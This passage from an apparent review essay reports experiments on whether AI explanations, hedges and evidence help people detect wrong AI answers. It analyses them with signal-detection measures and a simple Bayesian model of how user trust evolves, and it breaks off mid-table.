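The rule also shows why many explanations change nothing. C is the effort that the easiest way to check takes, and sometimes that way is to work out the answer oneself. If that is easy, people can catch errors without an explanation. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the original problem, it doesn't make checking any easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that both happened in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues. People could easily judge for themselves whether a review was positive, while the arguments about LSAT questions took effort to follow.

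### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

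| What the researchers changed | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path in easy and medium mazes | 170 | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path in hard mazes | 170 | Fell |
| Gave written directions instead of a highlighted path, in medium and hard mazes | 340 | Rose |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, in hard mazes | 15 saw the blue path | Fell to 0% |
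| Raised the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, in hard mazes | 114 | Fell |

The easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Highlighting made no difference in the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, since people could solve those at a glance. It didn't help in the medium mazes either, though they had expected it to. In the hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and seemed to make people more accurate overall.

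The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the highlighted path. But readers had to trace them through the maze one step at a time, and those who got them overrelied about as much as people who got no explanation. This matters for language models because their explanations are mostly in words, and an explanation may contain everything needed to expose an error but still be too much work to use.

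The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate the amount at which people liked both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So they gave up more for explanations that saved them more effort, although 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

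These mazes were close to ideal for an explanation to help. Every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and nobody needed special knowledge to see that a path can't go through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't produce such perfect explanations. A language model's explanation can support a wrong answer with statements that are all true, as in the Los Angeles example, so a reader who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

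### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the source of the promising LSAT results mentioned earlier, also reports that explanations helped much less with visual puzzles. In these puzzles, people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape.

In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

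A second experiment compared different kinds of support, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Students who read a language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 16.2% of the time. Students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option did so 37.5% of the time.

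With four wrong answers per person, those percentages come to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives a p-value of .055 for the differences between the groups, just above the usual threshold of .05. The two groups also got their answers from different AI systems, and the researchers picked the puzzles separately for each group, so one group's errors may have been harder to spot. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The researchers dropped that claim in an August 2026 revision, which seems right given how small the groups were.

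The LSAT experiment had 80 students, again in groups of 20 and with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who read the model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The score was 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers, 47.0% for those who saw probabilities, and 55.5% for those who read short explanations by human experts.

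The evidence that these explanations helped people correct errors is weaker than the evidence that they raised accuracy. People who read the explanations corrected 38 of 80 errors, compared with 22 of 80 for people who saw only the answers. The paper reports the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. If we treat each decision as independent, the differences in error correction across the four groups have a p-value of about .07. Much of the gain in accuracy came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, 89.2% instead of 62.5%.

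Even so, the contrast between the two tasks fits the view well. A reader can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage, which is also in words. To check a description of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, much like tracing written directions through a maze. The researchers also suggest this, but they note that the model and the quality of the explanations differed between the two tasks too.

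The LSAT explanations may also have succeeded because they covered every answer option. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about each, so readers could compare its case for one option with what it wrote about the others. This resembles Fok and Weld's proposal to draw the paths to all three exits. The experts' explanations were limited to a couple of sentences, so the model's advantage over them may have come from covering more options rather than from better writing.

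### Evidence close at hand

The evidence needed to answer a factual question is usually outside the question, so a reader can't check an explanation just by rereading the question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, some saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs, and others saw both or neither. The verdict in the explanations was right 78% of the time.

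People were right about 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. The explanations were also much quicker, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time. On the same claims, people with the paragraphs were right 54% of the time, and those who saw only the claim 49%.

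These explanations were quick to read but gave people little to check them against. People most often caught a wrong one by noticing that it contradicted itself. For instance, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called the claim false, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noted, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

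When people had the paragraphs as well as a wrong explanation, their accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but with 16 people in each group this could easily be chance. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs. Accuracy stayed low partly because the paragraphs didn't always contain the necessary evidence. GPT-3.5's verdict was right 80% of the time when they did and 68% when they didn't, so the model made more mistakes (higher p) in the cases where readers had less to check them against (lower q).

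Evidence may be more useful when there is less of it to read. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran the fact-checking experiment in which most people opened the evidence, reported in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two passages that people could open with a click in the same window. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The table shows what each group did, with d′ and c calculated from the published acceptance rates.

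| | Opened every passage | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

People who saw explanations opened less of the evidence but were just as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations quoted or summarised the relevant parts of the passages, so people may have needed to read less to judge the verdicts equally well. In that case, the explanations did make checking easier, but people did less work instead of catching more errors. It is also possible that the passages they didn't open would have changed few minds.

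Warren and colleagues think people opened this evidence more often than Theta's links because it was in the same window as the AI's verdict. The task probably helped too. Unlike casual chatbot users, their participants had to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use, which gave them an obvious reason to look for mistakes.

People who trusted the AI less were somewhat more likely to use the evidence (the correlation was −0.29). One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The rule predicts this when p is high. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so some people may have lost trust because they used the evidence and found that the AI was wrong.

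### Which errors people notice

Even a reader who looks for mistakes may not find them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to see which ones people would notice. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, with step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers left out a necessary step (an omission), reversed an earlier claim (a contradiction) or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description (a hallucination).

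Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system with similar judgments. In the table, a verdict is "right" if it matches the answer in the collection of moral scenarios the researchers used.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, all verdicts | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
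|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

About two thirds of people noticed the contradictions and hallucinations, but only four in ten noticed the omissions. If we treat reports of errors in sound reasoning as false alarms, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. These figures measure how well people told flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. They may be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers asked people directly whether there was an error.

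People who noticed an error trusted the system less, with average trust of 1.99 compared with 3.12 among people who missed one. Those who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

Omissions are a serious problem for the idea that easy checking is enough. Suppose the model quotes clause 17 of the lease, which allows pets, but leaves out clause 23, which requires the landlord's written consent. The tenant looks up clause 17, finds the quotation accurate, and gets a cat without getting consent. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in six AI models' reasoning when no mistakes had been planted. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention.

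AI models had the same difficulty when asked to look for the planted errors. In a test that asked each question five times, the model found contradictions every time but omissions only 28% of the time. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found omissions 90% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

Tone made a smaller difference. People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used hedging words such as "might", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it used confident phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording did not change how much they trusted the system or agreed with its verdict. These percentages include people who read sound reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less likely to report errors whether or not the reasoning contained any.

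The verdict had a much larger effect. Trust correlated closely with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People even trusted contradictory reasoning with the right verdict (3.10) more than sound reasoning with the wrong one (1.97). This is somewhat reasonable, since most people have their own views on moral questions, and a verdict they find wrong is a good reason to doubt the system that produced it. But readers often turn to a model because they have no view of their own, and then they can't use the verdict to judge the reasoning.

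A wrong verdict also made people more suspicious of the reasoning without making them better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. They reported errors in 27% of sound explanations that ended in a wrong verdict, compared with 4% of those that ended in a right one. They also reported more of the real errors, but the extra false alarms outweighed this. For contradictions, d′ (a measure of how well people told flawed explanations from sound ones) was about 1.9 when the verdict was right and 1.5 when it was wrong.

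## The view that explanations make people sceptical

An explanation can make a reader doubt an answer by giving her something to object to. If a model answers a geography question with only "Reno", a reader who doesn't know the map has no reasoning to check. If the model adds three sentences about the Californian coast, she may notice a contradiction or an admission that the model isn't sure, and trust the answer less than if she had seen it alone. The same could happen if the explanation included arguments against the answer or was hard to follow.

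Such doubts help her only if wrong answers cause more of them than right ones do. Suppose a certain flaw appears in a share f_w of the explanations of wrong answers and a share f_r of the explanations of right ones. By Bayes' rule, someone who notices the flaw should update like this:

odds that the answer is wrong = odds before noticing × f_w / f_r

If a model is wrong 20% of the time, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. If 30% of its explanations for wrong answers contradict themselves but only 3% of those for right answers do, a contradiction raises the odds to 10 to 4, a 71% chance of error. But if 30% of its explanations for wrong answers and 25% of those for right answers are hard to follow, a hard-to-follow explanation raises the chance of error only from 20% to 23%. A reader who reacts as strongly to these explanations as to contradictions will reject many right answers,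 which raises c but barely increases d′.

### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to read an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. For each problem, they saw DeepSeek R1's answer, which was wrong half the time, and said whether they thought it was right. They were paid $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

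One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers people judged right that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right

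The table gives their acceptance rates and false trust. It also gives d′, c and the number of sound decisions per 100 answers, all calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c | Sound decisions, model 50% right | Sound decisions, model 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
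| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 57.5 | 62.6 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.0 | 67.6 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

None of the explanations made people harder to convince than a bare answer did. Even the group that read arguments against every answer had almost the same c as the group that read no arguments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice that draws on several types of data, also gives little support to the idea that explanations make people sceptical on average. In that experiment, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

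Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided format improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On d′, which measures that ability, people who read traces scored 0.57, slightly higher than the 0.54 of those who read both sides. Trace readers accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw bare answers, and the same share of the wrong ones. If the traces had merely persuaded people, they should have accepted more of the wrong answers too.

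Both the two-sided format and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the bare answer did, although the paper describes the two-sided format as the only one that did. False trust was highest for the bare answers, even though Palod and colleagues write that traces and justifications increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the bare-answer result to the participants' limited knowledge.

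False trust is also an awkward measure for comparing explanations. People accepted more wrong answers when they came with a justification than when they came alone (58.0% against 54.2%). False trust still fell, because acceptance of right answers rose even more. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust for answers without a justification would be about 18%.

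Each group made only roughly 200 judgements. If we treat the judgements as independent, the difference between two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.26. The trace group and the two-sided group are each about one and a half standard errors above the bare-answer group, which could easily be chance, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.54 is far smaller than the standard error. The only evidence that the two-sided format reduces overreliance is a difference of seven answers, since people accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers in that group and 52 of 96 in the bare-answer group.

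### Arguing both sides

Two-sided arguments are still a sensible idea. Palod and colleagues compare them to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. This works for a reader who can't solve the problem only if the case against a wrong answer looks stronger than the case against a right one.

One of their examples suggests that it may not. The problem is to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer is right. The case against it is that someone could misapply a symmetry property, make a slip when integrating by parts or forget a factor of one half. R1 made none of these mistakes, and the case against it includes no claim that it did. A student could write much the same paragraph about almost any answer to a calculus problem. By the rule above, such a paragraph has a ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

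Readers may have sensed this, since they still accepted more right answers with the two-sided arguments than with bare answers. Si and colleagues also gave people a case for each side in their fact-checking experiment. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than those who only read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

The benefit may depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Among those who might have solved it, accuracy was 47.4% with bare answers, 61.7% with traces and 64.0% with two-sided arguments. These participants could at least look for the error described in the argument against the answer. Among those who could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with bare answers, 58.9% with traces and 56.7% with two-sided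 arguments.

People who said they knew the solution were right 80.0% of the time with bare answers and 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments. Few people can solve these problems at a glance, so this group is probably tiny, and the drop is weak evidence that the arguments against an answer made people doubt what they knew.

### When a reasoning trace puts people off

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Participants found the trace the least helpful for understanding R1, although it was the only one of these texts that R1 produced while working out the answer. They preferred an account from a model that had not helped solve the problem.

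The traces are unpleasant to read. In the integral example, R1 writes out the symmetry property, expresses doubt about it, derives it again, solves the problem, expresses doubt about the property once more and then works out how to format its reply. The justification covers the same mathematics in a few tidy steps.

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how people judged the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and when they didn't.

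| | Judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 113 | 89% | 84% | 0.20 | −1.11 |
| Trace, not helpful | 87 | 53% | 22% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Summary, helpful | 128 | 83% | 71% | 0.41 | −0.76 |
| Summary, not helpful | 72 | 32% | 18% | 0.44 | 0.68 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer. Those who found it unhelpful became much more sceptical, mostly of wrong answers. With summaries, people who found them unhelpful were just as sceptical of right answers, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about the same whether or not people found the summary helpful. One possible reason is that a full trace shows where the model got stuck, while a 250-word summary hides this and gives only a general impression of quality.

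This is the best evidence in the experiment that reading an explanation can produce well-placed doubt, but participants rated the reasoning after they had judged the answer. Someone who had already decided that R1 was wrong, for whatever reason, would be unlikely to say that its reasoning had been helpful. Palod and colleagues warn against taking these sceptics' higher accuracy as a sign that the explanations were good.

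### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested the effect of flawed reasoning by varying the reasoning while keeping the answer the same. Their 68 participants each asked a chatbot six factual questions, such as "Is Miami a city on the American West Coast?" The chatbot answered no. In one version of the reasoning, it placed Miami in Florida and then defined the West Coast. In the other, it placed Miami in California, then noted that the city lies on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast.

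People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Mismatches between the reasoning and the answer particularly bothered them. One person wrote that "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else", and that this had made them more wary.

The chatbot's answer about Miami is right in both versions, and the same seems to be true of the other questions. If so, every additional rejection was a mistake, and the flawed reasoning caused only underreliance. The experiment can't show whether people would have doubted wrong answers even more. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning, but even the group that wasn't shown the reasoning at first could click a button to see it.

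The moral-judgement experiment by Park and colleagues included both right and wrong verdicts. Planted contradictions lowered trust by 1.35 points on a seven-point scale when the verdict was right and by 0.42 when it was wrong, partly because trust in wrong verdicts was already low and had little room to fall. The researchers also planted the contradictions regardless of whether the verdict was right, so a contradiction did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

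Flaws that arise naturally, like the contradictions in some of the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested, may be more informative. How much a reader should make of a contradiction depends on how often current models contradict themselves when their answers are right. Even without knowing that rate, someone who can't check an answer has reason to be wary of a model that makes errors such as placing Miami in California.

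Flaws also can't make anyone sceptical if people overlook them, and omissions are the easiest to overlook. Park and colleagues counted how often people missed a planted error and also strongly agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. This happened in 27.5% of cases with omissions, about twice as often as with contradictions (14.5%) or hallucinations (13.0%).

### Words that express doubt

A model's explanation can also include a caution to the reader. Sun and colleagues ended some of their explanations with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question" or "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question." They left the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

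| | No such sentence | Certain | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.96 | 5.31 |

So a single sentence with no factual content changed the acceptance rate by 12 points. But people accepted at least 84% of the answers whichever version of the sentence they saw. Most adults know roughly where Miami is, so a hesitant answer may not change their minds. The effect might be larger on questions people can't answer themselves.

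The sentences in this experiment were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Several participants still said that such statements helped them decide how much to trust the AI, but they didn't know the sentences were arbitrary and had little reason to think otherwise. Real hedges are useful to the extent that models hedge more when they are wrong.

Models hedge more often when they are wrong, but not by much. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged, without being asked to, in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors came without any warning. Some questions lacked information needed to answer them, so the models had to guess what the user meant. They stated their guess or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471 such answers.

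From these figures, the ratio f_w / f_r is about 2.2. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a hedge would raise the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 36%, and the absence of a hedge would lower it to about 17%. A hedged answer from such a model is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who rejected every hedged answer would throw out about nine right answers and five wrong ones of every hundred the model gave. The models in the study were wrong far more often, and 64.0% of their hedged answers were wrong, so rejecting those answers would have been reasonable.

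Models' explanations also often contain words of certainty. Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models and found words such as "definitely" in roughly 35 to 50% of them, and hedges such as "might" in 24 to 48%.

An explanation can also identify the source of the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues generated such explanations with a method that finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has the model describe how these affect its certainty. They expected these explanations to reduce overreliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies. But compared with ordinary explanations of the verdict, the explanations of uncertainty mostly made people more cautious about right and wrong verdicts alike.

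### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

A conversational style can make people less sceptical of a chatbot. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false health information that the participants believed came from a new AI assistant. One version of the assistant was much more conversational than the other, and people found its information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement or of detecting emotions. In their account, a conversational assistant brings this belief to mind less, so people are less suspicious.

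Some of the information was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article about the study). A conversational style gives the reader no reason to believe this claim.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. Some saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and some had none of these. The warning icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. As with Theta's links, those who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with.

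Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report in *The Decision to Verify* that whether people check a chatbot's answers depends heavily on the person. Some participants always checked and others never did. They also found that a warm style made people agree more with incorrect answers.

Everything Liao and Sundar's assistant told people was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button would have made people distrust accurate health information too. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments in which a chatbot made both true and false claims about a dataset, with citations that opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than without any explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the program code instead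 did less to lower ratings of incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to read.

### Aimed scepticism and general distrust

Readers show aimed scepticism when they doubt mainly wrong answers, and general distrust when they doubt right and wrong answers alike. An experimenter who only measures how much people trust a model may be unable to tell the two apart, but an experiment with puzzle pieces shows how different they can be.

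*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings in which a person told an AI, GPT-4.1, which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place on a board the person couldn't see. The AI often chose the wrong piece and replied by repeating the instruction. In the recordings used for the experiment, it was right only 36% of the time. In the experiment, 210 people read these conversations from the instructor's side and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

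One group read the AI's original messages. Three others also read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, which they could compare with the instruction. Two of these three groups saw expressions of doubt as well. For one, the researchers added doubts only to wrong moves, covering about half of the errors. For the other, doubts appeared wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty. A fifth group read the original messages but could also see the board. The table shows the acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

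| | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| With description, doubts only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| With description, doubts from the AI's own estimates | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

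The two groups that read expressions of doubt saw the same wording, and only the placement of the doubts differed. Both groups were equally cautious overall, with a c of about −0.14 and −0.13, but one spotted errors about as well as people who could see the board, while the other did little better than chance.

Based on its own estimates, the AI expressed doubt about 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People accepted 49% of the right moves that came with a doubt, compared with 87% of the same moves when they saw only a description. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people accepted 62% of its moves, compared with 56% with the description alone, perhaps because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Each group had only about 42 people, and the differences between the description alone and the description with the AI's own doubts were not statistically significant. However,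 people were significantly better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the doubts were well placed than when they were badly placed.

This experiment was a hard test of the AI's own doubts, because on the moves it used, the AI's estimates distinguished right placements from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Across all the recorded moves, they did somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.65). Doubts based on a better signal should help more. The well-placed doubts required researchers who already knew which moves were wrong. Those results show what a perfectly informed AI could achieve by hedging half its errors, but no current system has that information.

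Poelitz and colleagues also studied short messages about a move in a puzzle, which are much simpler than a page of reasoning about a medical or legal question. But their acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of how much general distrust harms decisions. For a model that is right 36% of the time, as in this study, adding the AI's own doubts to the description lowers the number of sound decisions per 100 only from 56 to 54. If people responded the same way to a model that is right 80% of the time, the number would fall from 71 to 58. Warnings and other interventions that reduce reliance on right and wrong answers alike carry the same risk, which grows as models improve.

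## What people learn from a series of explained answers

Using a chatbot every day may not teach people how far to trust it, because they can learn only from the errors they notice, and many errors in explained answers go unnoticed. If its explanations make people too trusting at first, a few bad answers should correct that, but only if people recognize them as bad. A run of good answers should reassure people who start out too wary.

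### How unnoticed errors distort experience

A simple model illustrates the problem, though it isn't a finding about real people. Suppose a reader keeps a mental tally of the answers that seemed right to her. The tally includes the right answers she didn't doubt and the wrong answers whose errors she missed:

perceived accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here a is the model's true accuracy, d is the share of its errors that she notices, and f is the share of its right answers that she doubts. The table shows what she will come to believe about a model that is right 80% of the time.

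| Errors noticed (d) | Right answers doubted (f) | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 80% | 0% | 84% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

In the first row, she will be surer of her 96% estimate after a thousand answers than after twenty, but the estimate will be just as wrong. In the third row, she notices most of the errors but underrates the model because she also doubts a fifth of its right answers. In the last row, she accepts as many wrong answers as she doubts right ones, so she gets the model's accuracy exactly right even though she misjudges eight answers in every hundred.

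The formula can also be written as (1 − d) + a(d − f), which shows how well people can learn from experience to tell a good model from a bad one. If one model is 30 points more accurate than another, it will seem only 30 × (d − f) points more accurate. Someone who doubts right and wrong answers equally often will see no difference between the two models.

The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used illustrate how small this difference can be. Suppose every answer that people accepted seemed right to them. Then people who saw bare answers noticed 46% of the errors and doubted 40% of the right answers. To them, a model that is right 80% of the time would seem only about two points more accurate than one that is right half the time. People who read reasoning traces noticed the same share of errors but doubted only 25% of the right answers, so they would see a gap of about six points.

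Explanations that merely persuade lower both d and f and make every model look good. Explanations that are easy to check raise d, so a bad model's record starts to look bad. Someone who thinks errors are rare has less reason to check the next answer, so an inflated impression of a model can sustain itself.

### First impressions

People already have some belief about how often a model is right before they see its first answer, because they have heard about chatbots from friends and the news, and have usually tried one. Statisticians often describe such a starting belief, or *prior*, with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers that work like counts of right and wrong answers already seen. Someone with a Beta(4, 1) prior expects the model to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen four right answers and one wrong one. Each new answer adds one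 to either the right or the wrong count.

Early answers have a large effect on a person's estimate of the model's accuracy because she has seen few answers so far. If she notices that the first answer is wrong, her estimate falls from 80% to 67%. If she notices the same error after 20 right answers, it falls only from 96% to 92%.

The next table gives average results for someone with this prior who sees two failures before she starts using the model. The model is again right 80% of the time, and she never doubts a right answer.

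| | Before use | After 5 answers | After 20 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, every error noticed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two failures shown, every error noticed | 57% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| No examples, one error in five noticed | 80% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Two failures shown, one error in five noticed | 57% | 73% | 86% | 93% |

If she notices every error, the two failures make her too wary for a while, but the effect wears off. If she notices only one error in five, the extra wariness helps, but it also wears off. Her estimate passes the true figure after about ten answers and keeps rising, so a warning at the start can't replace noticing errors later.

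In this model, the order of the answers doesn't affect the final estimate, so two people who see the same 20 answers in different orders will agree at the end. With real people, the order may affect the estimate.

### Finding out whether the answer was right

The simplest way to make people notice errors is to point them out. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was either right or wrong, and concerned snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator meant to help them judge the answer, such as a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources.

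At first, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. High-confidence indicators raised ratings by 0.15 compared with low-confidence ones, about the same as the gap between right and wrong answers, although the indicators were unrelated to correctness.

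Once the next screen showed whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but trust differed by almost two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The Beta model predicts this larger drop for people who expected a right answer. The ratio of about three to one would fit a prior of roughly 76%, though a rating on a five-point scale isn't a probability.

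Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show how people would have treated the chatbot's next one. Jones, Wong and colleagues studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

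On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded on the fifth question.

| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
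|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
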